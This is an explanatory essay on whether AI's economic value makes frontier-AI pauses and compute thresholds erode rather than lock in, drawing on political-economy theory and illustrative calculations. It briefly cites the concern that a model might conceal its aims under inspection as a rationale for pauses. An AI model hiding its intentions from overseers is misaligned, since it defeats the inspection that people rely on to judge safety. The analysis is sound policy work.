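# Whether AI's economic value makes precautionary restrictions self-eroding

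## What the argument claims and what it would predict

A precautionary restriction limits a technology before anyone has proven that it does harm. It may be a ban, a moratorium (a temporary ban), a licence requirement or a cap, and it may come from a law or a company's own pledge. Since 2023, scientists, businesspeople and campaigners have asked for such restrictions on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. In a 2023 open letter, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, asked AI companies to stop training their largest models for six months. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, describes a far stricter proposal by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want nations to enforce an indefinite global ban on advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it and research into better algorithms.

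In *Pause For Thought* (2023), the blogger Scott Alexander reviewed a debate among forecasters and AI-risk activists and found some agreement on how a workable pause would run. Governments would ban models trained with more computation than some limit, such as the amount used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time. They would monitor high-performance chips to enforce the ban at home and refuse to export those chips to countries that did not join the pause.

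### Lock-in and erosion

A precautionary restriction erodes when it loses force while the reasons for it still hold, whether through repeal, delay, exemptions, weak enforcement or evasion. The opposite problem is lock-in, where a restriction outlasts the reasons for it because it has become hard to lift.

Suppose a government sets a compute threshold, a legal limit on the computation used to train a model, because no test can tell whether a larger model is hiding its intentions. Lock-in would occur if researchers had a good test ten years later, but the limit stayed because the agency that runs the system, the trades that compete with AI and a nervous public all preferred it. The limit would instead erode if no test ever arrived and parliament exempted military contractors, postponed enforcement twice and then stopped paying the inspectors. It would still be law and the reason for it would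 still hold, but hardly anyone would have to obey it.

A rule's duration alone is not enough to identify lock-in or erosion, since a rule may last thirty years because the danger does, or a legislature may repeal it on good evidence of safety.

People who fear that restrictions on AI will become locked in often point to nuclear power and genetically modified crops. Others reply that AI differs from both because its economic and military payoffs are so large and so widely shared that pressure to relax any restriction would never stop. If they are right, restrictions are more likely to erode than to become locked in.

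### Barnett's case for lock-in

Matthew Barnett's *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023), part of the debate that Alexander reviewed, states the fear most explicitly. Barnett distinguishes past moratoria that ended quickly, such as the 1974 halt to recombinant DNA research and the 2014 moratorium on gain-of-function research, from those that became law. The latter include the 1958 moratorium on above-ground nuclear tests, which states codified in the 1963 treaty, and national moratoria on human cloning and heritable genome editing.

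He then puts the chance at between 10% and 50% that society will impose legal restrictions on advanced AI that have no fixed, predictable expiry date and delay its spread by more than ten years compared with laissez-faire. By advanced AI he means systems that can automate nearly all human intellectual labour at a running cost below $25 per subjective hour. The range is his personal judgement rather than the output of a model.

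Barnett's estimate is also a probability for the whole sequence, including governments imposing a restriction in the first place, so the chance that a restriction persists once it exists must be higher. For illustration, if the chance of any legal restriction on advanced AI were 60%, his range would imply a chance of roughly 17% to 83% that the restriction was long and open-ended. His two features do not quite amount to lock-in, since a twelve-year ban on systems that remained dangerous throughout would also count towards his estimate.

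Barnett sees three routes to such an outcome:

1. Governments write an indefinite pause into law from the start, out of a broad fear of AI like the present fear of human cloning.
2. Governments adopt a temporary pause and then extend it, as Germany did after 2011, when a three-month nuclear moratorium became part of a full phase-out.
3. Regulators keep AI nominally legal but set requirements so strict that nobody can meet them, which is how he reads the flat capacity of American nuclear power since 1990.

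Barnett expects a temporary pause to be extended by default, mainly because of the burden of proof. Many people in the field worry most about a model that conceals its aims even under close inspection, and nobody has a method for strictly proving that a new system does not do this. Barnett thinks nobody could satisfy a law requiring such proof within six months, and possibly not for decades or even centuries. He adds that ending a pause could cause a sudden jump in capability from unused hardware (the compute overhang), and that governments that see the jump coming may prefer to keep the pause. A pause would also attract supporters with other motives, such as workers who fear for their jobs or people who like the status quo.

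If a restriction lasts because it has gained new supporters, that is lock-in in the ordinary sense, because the restriction then depends on something other than its original purpose. If it lasts because nobody can prove the systems safe, the case is less clear. The proof may be missing because the systems may well be dangerous, in which case the reasons for the pause still hold and its length is not a defect. The pause becomes lock-in only if even a perfectly safe system would fail the standard. Barnett's "centuries" suggests that he expects such a standard, but a legislature could choose a lower one.

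David Manheim had argued in the debate for a regulator modeled on the US Food and Drug Administration. In a passage that Alexander quotes, he writes that Barnett mostly convinced him that restrictions could delay advanced AI by a decade. He remained unconvinced of lock-in, the claim that a policy would stay in place indefinitely even if people agreed it was irrelevant.

### The opposite case from the same essay

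Barnett first argues that a pause could easily last, then that a long one would be extremely hard to keep. Without strong global coordination, any nation could break the agreement and develop AI alone, which he estimates might make it richer than the rest of the world combined within a decade. He compares this to tax havens. Governments broadly agree that they want a high minimum tax on capital and have tried several times to get rid of havens, but havens persist because being one is profitable. He thinks the gain from defecting on AI would be much bigger, and that the falling cost of training would let more and more actors pursue it.

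So enforcement would have to outweigh the incentive for every nation, and every actor within it, to defect and grow rich. Barnett concludes that a pause of more than a few decades would plausibly need a global police state, though he calls this conclusion uncertain. He says it could mean either that an indefinite pause is infeasible or that trying to keep one would do terrible damage. Zach Stein-Perlman, replying under the essay, found the infeasibility reassuring. He expected the pause to erode, because people and states would almost certainly give it up before they accepted totalitarianism.

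Barnett's two claims are compatible in their timing. A restriction could still be in force after fifteen years, long enough to count as indefinite on his definition, and collapse in its thirtieth year. His proposed mechanism makes the claims harder to reconcile. If one defector could outgrow the whole world in ten years, something must keep every government from defecting for the first ten. Perhaps that growth is not yet achievable, or few countries have the chips, or governments do not believe the forecasts. Barnett does not specify which, and the answer matters because each explanation implies a different date at which the pressure to defect would start to have an effect.

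*The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) argues that efforts to prevent a technology will fail when it offers "quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages" to its adopters. It explains apparent counterexamples by what each technology offered. Nuclear power was easy to constrain because coal, oil, gas and hydroelectric plants do much the same job at a similar price. Nuclear weapons had no such substitute, and many countries built them despite international efforts to stop them. The paper accepts human cloning as a real exception so far, but argues that cloning would take many decades to give anyone a competitive edge, so a single generation of abstention is weak evidence that restraint will last.

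This is the clearest statement of the erosion view, but the three men write for Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all jobs, and the essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply. They also concede that delaying or regulating a technology may be possible, and deny only that humanity can forgo it altogether. Many precautionary restrictions aim just to delay. A moratorium that held for eight years and then broke would fit their thesis and might still have given its supporters most of what they wanted. Luke Drago, a co-founder of Workshop Labs, goes further in his reply, *Technocalvinism*. He rejects total technological determinism and argues that societies can choose to develop some technologies before others.

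### Who else expects which failure

Nora Belrose, another participant in the 2023 debate, predicted that political pressure to lift a pause would mount as countries outside it caught up. In the same list of consequences, which Alexander reproduces, she also predicted that the question of when to lift the pause would turn into a culture war with little connection to the state of safety research. This second prediction points away from erosion, since a culture war could keep a restriction in place as easily as end it.

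Alexander reports that most participants thought any pause would be temporary. He was less sure because of the example of housing. He suggests that people a hundred years ago would have said only a hypercompetent police state could stop California from building houses, yet the state has more or less managed it with ordinary regulation. Barnett replied by email that zoning powers go back to a 1926 Supreme Court ruling and that people at the time did worry about this outcome. His stronger point was that a ban on AI can have no exceptions, since a ban in the United States achieves little if a firm can train the model in Switzerland. Alexander ended up divided. He concluded from his own model of the situation that a pause would not last for decades, but governments' general record of blocking things merely by making them annoying led him to answer "maybe".

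Carl Shulman, who researches the long-run effects of AI, gives the economic side of the argument in a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*. He describes a world in which a country that delays risks falling behind rivals whose economies grow to ten, a hundred and then a thousand times the size of its own. He grants that legal limits on building have pushed housing prices in New York and San Francisco to several times the cost of construction. But he does not expect such limits to stop AI-driven growth, because places like China and Dubai allow intense construction, and more of it happens where the payouts are higher. This explains where growth would happen, but it implies that restrictions would erode only if the places that keep them feel the loss and respond to it.

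In the second part of his 80,000 Hours interview, Shulman says he did not sign the letter asking for a six-month pause, partly because an early voluntary pause might use up the chance of a later one, when each extra month would be worth much more. He says he might judge a binding agreement backed by all the great powers differently. He also expects clear evidence of spectacular capabilities to create much greater political momentum for restrictions. This considerably complicates the erosion argument, because the capabilities that increase AI's economic value would also increase alarm about it.

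One danger Bostrom lists is that a pause "calcifies into a de facto permaban", and he says the risk depends on who imposes the pause. If a leading developer spends its lead on extra safety work, its pause ends when a competitor catches up. A government moratorium is more likely to last too long, especially if it grows out of a mass movement that stigmatises the idea of superintelligence rather than out of technocratic calculation. A tightly enforced international ban is the most likely to become permanent, because development could not continue anywhere. If enforcement were loose, work would continue in the least cooperative states or in secret.

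Bostrom also describes how postponement could keep repeating even without vested interests behind it. If the people who decide are always neither very old nor very sick, each of them does better by waiting a few more decades. When the date arrives, a new cohort is in charge and has the same reason to wait. He thinks competition among several actors would probably prevent this, and worries more that it would happen under a single dominant actor or an international body with wide discretion.

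### Four premises and their predictions

The erosion argument needs four premises, and each could be false while the others are true. None of these writers lays out the argument step by step, so this version combines parts of their work.

| Premise | What one would observe if it were true | What one would observe if it were false |
|---|---|---|
| Size: the payoffs are very large | Firms and states with the restricted models pull visibly ahead of those without them | Permitted models do nearly the same work, and places under the restriction lose little |
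| Spread: many people, firms and states share the payoffs | Complaints about the restriction come from many industries, regions and parties | A few developers and their investors would take most of the gain, while other people notice no loss or expect to be worse off |
| Conversion: the payoffs turn into political or military pressure | Lobbying, votes and demands from defence ministries grow as the restriction costs more | Those who would benefit do not organise, or do not know what they are missing, and officials pay no price for keeping the rule |
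| Predominance: the pressure outruns the forces that entrench rules | Lawmakers and companies weaken restrictions soon after they begin to bite, with no better evidence of safety, and the costliest go first | Costly restrictions survive years of organised pressure, or grow stricter |

The pressure against a restriction depends on forgone value, the benefit that the restriction withholds, rather than on the total value of AI. A cap on new training runs, for example, leaves every existing model in use. Even if AI were worth trillions of dollars a year, a cap could withhold only a small part of that, and the pressure against it would then be small too.

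California's housing restrictions have lasted even though the value they forgo is enormous and plain to see in house prices. A large forgone value is therefore not enough to erode a restriction, and a later step in the argument's chain must have failed in California. Anyone who thinks AI will be different has to explain why. In the answer about Switzerland, Barnett explains that people can use a model from anywhere, whereas a house in Nevada is a poor substitute for a house in San Francisco.

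That answer also shows that the premise about widely spread gains matters less for an international ban than for a domestic rule. A legislature may need a broad coalition before it repeals a popular rule, but an international ban loses most of its force once one capable state defects, even if that state keeps all the gains.

The Mechanize version risks being circular. If a restriction holds, one can always say afterwards that the technology's advantages were too slow or too modest, as Barnett and colleagues say of cloning. Testing the claim requires judging how quick and how large the advantages are before looking at whether the restriction survived. Deciding whether a relaxed rule was eroded also requires considering the evidence at the time, because supporters of the change will say the danger had passed and critics will say the government gave in to economic interests.

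### Why it matters before anyone imposes a restriction

Legislators must decide whether to restrict frontier AI before they know whether it is dangerous, so the worth of a restriction depends partly on what will happen to it later. Let *B* be the harm it averts if it lasts as long as the reasons for it do, *C* the loss it causes over that time, and *L* the further loss if it is locked in and stays in place afterward. Let *q* be the chance of lock-in and *e* the chance that the restriction erodes before it has done its work. On the crude assumption that an eroded restriction averts no harm but still causes the full loss *C*, its expected worth is (1 − *e*)*B* − *C* − *qL*. Take invented values of 100 for *B*, 20 for *C* and 300 for *L*. With a 30% chance of lock-in and no erosion, the restriction is worth −10, and a cautious legislator should not impose it. With a 5% chance of lock-in and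 a 50% chance of erosion, it is worth +15. With no lock-in and a 90% chance of erosion, it is worth −10 again. The claim that AI restrictions erode therefore removes the objection that they will become locked in, but if erosion is likely enough, it raises the objection that they won't last long enough to be worth imposing. The claim also changes what the legislator should work on, because an expiry date guards against lock-in but gives opponents of a fragile rule an easy opportunity to let it lapse.

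## What theories of politics say about costly restrictions

The legislator in that calculation has to guess both probabilities, since nobody can measure how long a restriction will last before a government imposes it. Economists and political scientists have argued for decades about why some costly policies collapse while others survive for generations, and their answers at least show what the guess should depend on. Most of their theories start with who gains and who loses. An interest is concentrated when a few people or firms each gain or lose a lot, and diffuse when many each gain or lose a little.

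### Why costly policies attract opposition

The best-known theoretical support for the erosion view is economist Gary Becker's *A Theory of Competition Among Pressure Groups for Political Influence* (1983). In his model of taxes and subsidies, a subsidised group and the taxpayers who fund it both spend money and effort on political pressure, and the balance between them determines the policy. Taxes and subsidies distort what people do, so taxpayers lose more than the subsidised group gains. Economists call the difference the deadweight cost. Becker concludes that a higher deadweight cost discourages pressure from the subsidised group and encourages pressure from taxpayers.

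The same reasoning applies to a restriction that protects one group at the expense of others. Suppose a restriction on AI is worth 10 to illustrators and costs everyone else 12, a net loss of 2. The illustrators would spend up to 10 to keep it and opponents up to 12 to remove it, so the two sides are almost evenly matched. Then AI improves, and the restriction costs everyone else 100 while still being worth only 10 to the illustrators. Opponents now have ten times as much at stake as the illustrators do. They could pay the illustrators 20 to drop their objections and still come out 80 ahead.

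Whether the restriction falls depends on how much of its stake each side can turn into political pressure. If supporters have a stake of 10 and convert half of it, they exert 5 units of pressure. If opponents, who are more scattered, convert a tenth of theirs, they exert 1.2 units when the restriction costs them 12 and 10 units when it costs them 100, so the restriction survives in the first case and falls in the second. The tipping point is a cost of 50, or 500 if opponents convert only a hundredth. These rates are invented, but they show that opponents can push harder as their costs rise and still lose.

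Some evidence for Becker's mechanism comes from taxation. Becker and Mulligan (2003), in *Deadweight Costs and the Size of Government*, found that countries with broad, fairly flat taxes had larger governments between 1973 and 1990. Such taxes waste less, so taxpayers would have less reason to resist them. This finding is a correlation across countries and concerns gradual changes in budget size, so it gives little guidance on how costly a ban must become before it collapses.

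Becker's model alone gives a reason to expect wasteful restrictions to erode, but not worthwhile ones. A restriction on frontier AI may avert a harm, and the people it protects then also benefit from it. If it spares them an expected loss of 150, the restriction in the example is worth 160 to its supporters and costs its opponents 100. It would survive if everyone applied political pressure in proportion to their stake. It erodes only if the people it protects apply much less than that, perhaps because they do not believe in the danger or because each of them bears a tiny share of it. Expecting worthwhile restrictions to erode therefore requires the further claim that people are worse at defending their safety than their income.

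### How a policy builds its own opposition

In Becker's model, it does not matter where the cost of a policy comes from. The political scientists Alan Jacobs and Kent Weaver asked in 2015 how a policy's own effects can build opposition to it, a process they call self-undermining feedback. They describe three mechanisms. Cerami, in *Self-Undermining Policy Feedback and Social Policy Making in Iraq*, restates them along with the conditions on which each depends:

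1. Organised groups suffer losses that they did not anticipate. The losses have to emerge after the policy begins, and they matter most when they fall on people who have already mobilised. A hospital association might accept a cap on training in its first year and turn against it when the cap holds up a diagnostic system that its members want.
2. Politicians exploit voters' dislike of losses. This works because people weigh losses more heavily than gains of the same size, but it also depends on how politicians frame the loss and on whether voters have the information to notice it.
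3. The menu of alternatives grows. People may tolerate a policy they dislike while they see nothing better, and abandon it when an alternative appears and a window of political opportunity opens.

The third mechanism can end a restriction without eroding it. If researchers invented a reliable test for hidden aims and a legislature replaced a training cap with that test, a rule would still address the danger. The mechanism would erode the restriction only if the alternative were cheaper for industry but did not address the danger adequately.

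The second mechanism is weaker against a restriction on AI than it first appears, because voters resent losing something they have, whereas a cap on future models withholds something they have never used. A politician would have to persuade them to see a medicine that was never developed, or slower wage growth, as a loss and to blame the cap for it. Jacobs and Weaver argued in *Policy Feedback and Policy Change* (2010) that feedback depends on political and technical conditions of this kind, and that it is too simple to assume positive feedback always stabilises policy and negative feedback always drives change.

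### Why the people who would gain may not organise

Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) gives the standard reason to doubt that large losses lead to strong political pressure. If a campaign succeeds in lifting a restriction, the benefit goes to everyone who wanted it lifted, including those who contributed nothing to the campaign. Each person therefore has a reason to leave the work to others, which economists call free riding.

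Suppose a restriction costs ten million people $500 each, or $5 billion in total, and a successful campaign against it would cost $50 million. If each person contributed $5, they could pay for the campaign and each save a hundred times that amount. But no single $5 contribution makes a visible difference, and if the campaign succeeds, everyone saves $500 whether or not they contributed. Now suppose the restriction is worth $1 billion to four firms that it shields from competition. Each has $250 million at stake and could profitably pay for a $50 million campaign alone. The restriction may then survive even though it costs people five times what the firms gain.

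In Olson's theory, large groups can organise if they offer members something that outsiders do not get, such as insurance or professional standing. This favours occupations that AI threatens, because doctors, lawyers and actors already have associations and unions that they formed for other reasons. People who would have benefited from a cheaper legal service have no such association.

James Q. Wilson, a political scientist, turned this reasoning into a table that classifies policies by whether their costs and benefits are concentrated or diffuse. He expected a different kind of politics in each cell. The AI examples are hypothetical.

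| | Costs fall on a few | Costs fall on many |
|---|---|---|
| **Benefits go to a few** | Interest-group politics: two organised sides fight. A rule makes AI developers pay film studios for training data. | Client politics: beneficiaries organise and the public hardly notices. A rule reserves the reading of medical scans for radiologists. |
| **Benefits go to many** | Entrepreneurial politics: the rule needs a champion who can rouse the public against an organised industry. A cap on training protects everyone and costs a few developers. | Majoritarian politics: neither side has much reason to organise, so general opinion decides. A rule slows all uses of AI slightly in return for slightly more safety. |

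Wilson's scheme gives the most reason to expect lock-in under client politics, since the radiologists will defend their rule every year and no patient will spend much time attacking it. Erosion is most likely under entrepreneurial politics, because a champion may win a law after a scandal, but the industry will still employ its lobbyists after the champion has moved on to another subject.

A cap on frontier training seems to belong in the entrepreneurial cell, but it may not stay there. If illustrators, translators and call-centre workers come to rely on the cap, it will have concentrated beneficiaries as well as diffuse ones, and there will be organised groups on both sides. Barnett expected a pause to attract supporters with other motives in this way. If the payoffs from AI are widely shared, more of the cap's cost is spread across many people, which moves it towards the right-hand column,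 where its opponents are harder to organise.

### How people who adapt to a policy come to defend it

Interest groups alone do not explain why policies persist. In their working paper *Policy Persistence* (1995, revised and published in 1999), Coate and Morris point out that if farmers are strong enough to keep a subsidy, they should have been strong enough to obtain it in the first place. To show that the past matters, one must explain why introducing a policy changes what people will later pay to keep it. Coate and Morris's explanation is that people make investments in order to benefit from the policy.

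An example with invented numbers illustrates their model. A firm earns 10 a year selling office software. It could instead run a translation agency staffed by people, which would earn 14 if the government banned machine translation and 5 if it did not. Moving from one business to the other costs 2. Before any ban, the firm would value a ban at 2, because it could move and make 12 instead of 10. Suppose the government imposes a ban for some temporary reason and the firm moves. When the ban comes up for renewal, the firm can make 14 if the ban continues, or 8 if the ban ends and the firm pays to move back. The ban is now worth 6 to the firm. If successful lobbying costs 4, the firm will lobby to keep the ban, even though it would not have lobbied to introduce it.

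The ban has also become less wasteful, so a politician is more willing to keep it. A ban that costs the public 11 causes a net loss of 9 before the firm moves but only 5 afterwards. If moving cost nothing, neither change would occur, and the earlier ban would have no influence on the later one. So a restriction should persist more where people have invested more money, training or time in adapting to it. Ottaviano and Bellettini's *Special Interests and Technological Change* describes a related conflict between generations, in which the old want to keep the technology they have learned and the young want the new one.

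A government might try to break this pattern by compensating the translators and lifting the ban, but they may not want compensation. *Inefficient Redistribution*, an article in the *American Political Science Review*, explains why farmers may prefer price subsidies to less wasteful forms of help. Subsidies keep people in farming, and farmers need numbers to protect their future political power. Translators who took a payment and left the trade would likewise give up the numbers that protect their political power.

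The conclusion depends heavily on the assumption, which Coate and Morris acknowledge, that only the firm can lobby, because the cost to each citizen is too small to justify organising. If citizens could lobby too, they would outbid the firm, and the wasteful policy would not survive. Frontier AI fits this assumption poorly, since a training cap costs some of the world's best-funded companies a great deal. The model is much better suited to a rule that mainly hurts consumers, such as the ban on machine translation. When several firms benefit from a policy, they may also free ride on one another's lobbying, and Coate and Morris show that the policy can then fail to persist even when citizens do not lobby.

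Adaptation can also make a restriction harder to impose. A bank that has rebuilt its customer service around a language model would have to rehire and retrain staff if it lost access. It will fight harder to keep the model than it would have fought to get it, for the same reason that the translation agency defends the ban.

Coate and Morris also conclude that politicians who care about the future may refuse to introduce a policy that would leave everyone better off if it lasted only one period, because they correctly foresee that it would stay. Zhao and Kling (2000), in *Policy Persistence in Environmental Regulation*, similarly find that a regulator who expects later changes to be costly should often make a smaller change now, or none. A legislature that feared lock-in might therefore begin with a weak restriction on AI. If that fear were mistaken, the restriction would have been too weak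 from the start, even without any erosion.

### When voters do not know whether they would gain

A ban can survive even if nobody lobbies and a majority would be better off without it. Fernandez and Rodrik (1991) explain how in *Resistance to Reform*, using trade policy as their example. The same argument applies to a ban on a technology, as in this example with 100 voters.

Forty voters know that lifting the ban would gain them 1 each. Among the other sixty, 20 would gain 1 and 40 would lose 1, but none of them knows which group they belong to. Each of the sixty therefore expects

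(20 × 1 − 40 × 1) / 60 = −1/3.

All sixty vote to keep the ban, so it stays by 60 votes to 40. If the government lifted it anyway, 60 people would find that they had gained and 40 that they had lost, for a net gain of 20. A majority would then vote against bringing it back. This can happen even if the voters are neither timid nor foolish, and even if they all know exactly how many people would gain and that most would support the change afterwards.

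Uncertainty can also lead voters to pass a reform that most of them will later oppose. In another of Fernandez and Rodrik's examples, 10% of the population knows that it will gain 0.3 each from a reform. Another 20% will also gain 0.3 each and the other 70% will lose 0.067 each, but people in these two groups don't know which one they are in, so they expect an average gain of about 0.015. Everyone votes for the reform, then most people find that they have lost and repeal it. Voters can correct this mistake because passing the reform reveals who lost. When they mistakenly reject a reform, they never learn who would have gained, so they reject it every time it comes to a vote.

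Fernandez and Rodrik cite trade liberalisation in Taiwan, South Korea, Chile and Turkey as historical support. Authoritarian governments opened these economies against the wishes of business, which later became the strongest defender of openness. Ciccone, in a comment on *Resistance to Reform* (2004), gives another reason why a change may stick. People move into the activities that the reform rewards, then vote to keep it even if they would have rejected it beforehand with full knowledge. A ban that lapses for a year, perhaps because a legislature missed an expiry date, could therefore be hard to restore.

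The example also shows what would defeat the ban:

- Larger gains for the undecided would do it. If each gainer among the sixty stood to win more than 2 rather than 1, the expected result would be positive and all sixty would vote to lift the ban without knowing who would win. But if only the forty certain gainers became richer, the vote would not change, even if they gained 50 each.
- So would a trial. Lifting the ban for 33 of the sixty, chosen at random, would on average reveal 11 gainers. Together with the original forty they would make 51 votes.
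- The forty could also buy support. A payment of 0.5 to each of the sixty would cost them 30 out of their gain of 40 and turn the expected loss of one-third into a small expected gain.

Fernandez and Rodrik are cautious about compensating the losers. Once the ban has gone, the 60 people who gained form a majority and could vote to stop paying the 40 who lost, so voters may not trust a promise of compensation. They also state that their result fails if lobbying can translate the strength of people's preferences into policy without friction. The 40 people who favour ending the ban have 40 at stake, whereas the 60 who oppose ending it together expect to lose only 20, so the ban would end if money rather than votes settled the contest.

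### Bans on unused technology and limits on technology in use

A ban on a technology that nobody has used should be harder to lift than a limit on one that people already use. Users know what the technology does for them, have often invested in using it, and experience the limit as a loss. If a government withdrew today's AI models, programmers who use them every day would know by the evening what they had lost, but they could only estimate what they would miss if it prevented the training of the next generation.

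A brief remark about technology by Coate and Morris supports this distinction. Before anyone invents a technology, nobody can use it, just as if a policy prohibited it. By the time the political decision arises, people have already built their working lives around its absence.

Frontier AI falls somewhere between these cases. The next model does not exist yet, but it will probably do much of what the current one does, only better, so people can use the current one to judge whether they are likely to gain from the next. They can also watch another country that has not imposed the restriction. Both sources of information weaken Fernandez and Rodrik's assumption that voters learn nothing while the status quo continues.

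However, better information may not lead voters to favour lifting the ban. If 55 of the sixty had stood to lose, it would only have shown a majority that it was right. An accountant who watched an AI system take over half the firm's work, for example, would have a fairly good idea that a better system might take over the rest. The erosion argument therefore holds only if most undecided people discover that they would gain, which is not guaranteed even though AI raises total income.

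The distinction also suggests that a precautionary legislature could more easily sustain a restriction if it acted before people adopted a technology, because it would meet less resistance than if it waited until a million businesses depended on it. But it would also have the least evidence of danger at that early stage, so the restriction would be harder to justify.

### Would widely shared payoffs increase the pressure?

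The second premise of the erosion argument was that many people, firms and states share the payoffs from AI. Whether this helps the argument depends on how a country makes decisions. When votes decide, as in Fernandez and Rodrik's example, gains help to end a restriction if they are widely spread, but not if they go only to a minority. When organised pressure decides, spreading the same gains over more people worsens free riding among those who would lobby to end the restriction.

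Suppose a cap withholds $100 billion in benefits a year. If the loss is spread evenly over 100 million households, each loses $1,000. A household that gave $100 to a repeal campaign would have to raise the chance of repeal by ten percentage points to recover its money from one year's benefit, which is impossible. Suppose instead that $40 billion of the loss falls on four developers and chip makers, at $10 billion each. Any of them could spend $100 million and recover it if the chance of repeal rose by one percentage point. The total loss is the same in both cases, but a campaign could pay for itself only in the second.

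This can work even if the payoffs do not go only to these firms. The economist George Stigler observes, in a passage reproduced in *Neil Komesar* (2006), a blog post about the legal scholar, that a large group whose members differ greatly in size can behave like a small one. Its largest members may treat themselves as a small industry if together they hold much of what is at stake. So millions of people could benefit from AI while four companies did nearly all the lobbying. The companies could also tell their users about a proposed restriction at little cost, turning people scattered across the public who benefit from AI into voters who know what they stand to lose.

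But large firms may not lobby to recover all the value that a restriction forgoes. In *Entry and Asymmetric Lobbying*, Baldwin and Robert-Nicoud argue that governments often support failing industries because firms in those industries lobby harder. On their account, new firms enter a growing industry and compete away whatever the existing firms win by lobbying, whereas investors stay out of a declining one, so its firms keep what they win. A developer that paid to abolish a training cap would have to share the benefit with every new competitor, so it might prefer a licence too expensive for start-ups. A chip maker with few rivals would lose less to new entrants and could sell to all developers, so it would have a stronger interest in full repeal. The same argument suggests that the trades AI is displacing may lobby harder than their size would suggest.

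*How long do policy changes matter* (Freitas-Groff, 2023) provides some evidence on which effect is larger. It compares more than 800 policies that narrowly passed or narrowly failed in US state referendums since 1900. Because a close vote could easily have gone the other way, the two groups should be similar in other respects. A century after the vote, just under 80% of the policies that passed were in force, compared with just under 40% of those that failed.

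Policies that directly affected more people, or had received more news coverage before the election, persisted less. This supports the view that broad effects make a policy easier to overturn, at least when voters can be asked directly. But neither Freitas-Groff's own rating of a policy's importance nor the policy's expected effect on public budgets predicted how long it lasted. This is some evidence against the view that costly policies fall soonest, but it is not a direct test of Becker, because a policy can cost the government little and still badly damage the economy.

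Freitas-Groff also found no evidence that policies create their own support. The explanation that fitted best was that a referendum comes at a peak of public interest, and afterwards people stop thinking about the subject. If that is the main reason policies last, AI restrictions may be unusually fragile, because an industry that releases a new product every few months keeps the subject in the news. However, the study counts a policy as in force if some version of it remains, so a law eroded by many exemptions could still look persistent.

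### When to expect erosion and when to expect lock-in

A restriction is most likely to erode when it imposes a large, visible loss on a few organised firms and protects a public that has stopped paying attention. The likelihood increases if people already use the technology, or can see others using it and conclude that they would benefit. These pressures don't depend on whether the danger has passed, so even a fully justified restriction may fail.

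For a restriction to become locked in, almost the reverse must hold for those who lose from it. Their losses must be thinly spread, or be benefits they have never had and cannot picture. Some group must also have a reason to defend the restriction after the danger has gone. This could be a profession that has organised its work around the rule or an inspectorate that exists to enforce it. Otherwise, the restriction may still last a long time through inattention, but few people will defend it when someone challenges it.

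Institutions can change the outcome even when the interests are the same. A veto point is a stage at which a court, chamber, agency or local authority can block a change. More veto points make a restriction harder to repeal, but also harder to pass. They give less protection against an agency that grants exemptions or a ministry that stops paying inspectors, because these steps may not need a vote. If the restriction has an expiry date, veto points help its opponents instead, because its supporters must get the renewal past every one of them.

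Most voters would never have used the models that a cap on frontier training would prevent, so they would have little reason to demand its repeal. The few companies opposing it would know exactly what they were losing and would have every reason to seek a higher threshold, a longer deadline or an exemption for their own projects. The most likely failure would be a cap that stayed popular and remained law but applied to fewer and fewer of the models it was meant to stop. By contrast, a rule that reserved medical advice for licensed doctors would have an organised profession behind it, while each patient would lose only a little. Its supporters could keep it long after an AI system had become the safer choice.

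## How the pressure changes the longer a restriction lasts

By the fifth year of a cap on frontier training, people would have built more of their work around existing AI models, developers would need less computation to train a model of any given ability, and more unused hardware would have piled up. The first two changes tend to weaken the cap. Unused hardware can weaken it too, but can also make governments afraid to lift it.

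### Dependence and company influence

Peter Barnett's *The Closing Window* (2026) examines how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI before they decide to use it. Barnett (not to be confused with Matthew Barnett) works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks from AI. He lists fifteen ways governments could lose this ability and rates each as reversible, difficult to reverse or almost impossible to reverse.

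He rates society's dependence on AI as difficult to reverse. As AI spreads through the economy, the armed forces and daily life, the most visible drawbacks of restraint grow. Investors also pay for data centres on the assumption that models will keep improving. People may come to value AI as an assistant, a companion or a source of medical advances, or may believe companies that promise such benefits before they exist.

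He thinks the influence of AI companies is reversible, but expects influence and dependence to make each other worse. A company with more users, for example, can mobilise more people against a rule, and more influence can help it win government contracts that bring in more users. Company leaders tend to believe in advanced AI and stand to gain enormously from it, so he expects them to lobby against restraint with growing resources, perhaps using their own models to sway the public.

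These ratings are Barnett's own judgements. He says nobody can identify a point of no return in advance, so the ratings don't include a date by which a government must act. He also concedes that job losses and misuse of AI could offset public support for it. For example, a translator who uses a model every day may still want to stop its successor.

A cap on training would leave people the models they already depend on. It would most affect investors who have paid for future progress and users who have come to expect a better model every few months.

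### How quickly a compute threshold loses force

A compute threshold limits the computation used to train a model, but the danger comes from what the model can do. Researchers keep finding ways to reach the same ability with less computation. Peter Barnett cites estimates that the amount needed falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. If the yearly factor is *r*, then after ln(100)/ln(*r*) years a developer could train an equally capable model with 1% of the original computation.

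| Yearly fall in the computation needed | Years to lose a factor of 100 | Years if limits on research halved the pace |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 4.2 | 8.4 |
| 4 times | 3.3 | 6.6 |
| 16 times | 1.7 | 3.3 |
| 60 times | 1.1 | 2.2 |

The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would require monitoring of training runs above 10²² operations, which 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips can perform in about a week. Models of that size have so far appeared harmless, though according to the draft, further research could change this. After a hundredfold gain in efficiency, those 16 chips could do in a week what 1,600 chips do now.

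This kind of erosion can happen without a vote, exemption or lobbying. The law could stay unchanged while developers trained dangerous models lawfully below the limit, or secretly on a few unmonitored chips. AI's economic value gives developers a motive to do this, but the calculation would be the same even if every voter and minister still supported the rule, so it is not evidence that governments will give in to political pressure.

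Evasion can still lead a government to relax a restriction. The government could instead lower the threshold as methods improve, but even at the slowest rate of improvement, it would have to cut the threshold to a ninth of its original level within two years. Each cut would extend the rule to more universities and small firms.

Cheaper chips make it cheaper to build a hidden cluster, though they do not change a threshold counted in operations. In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, Matthew Barnett notes that the price of computation has halved roughly every two to three years since 1945. He thinks that even if a ban raised hardware prices by 1,000%, hardware progress might cancel the increase within a decade.

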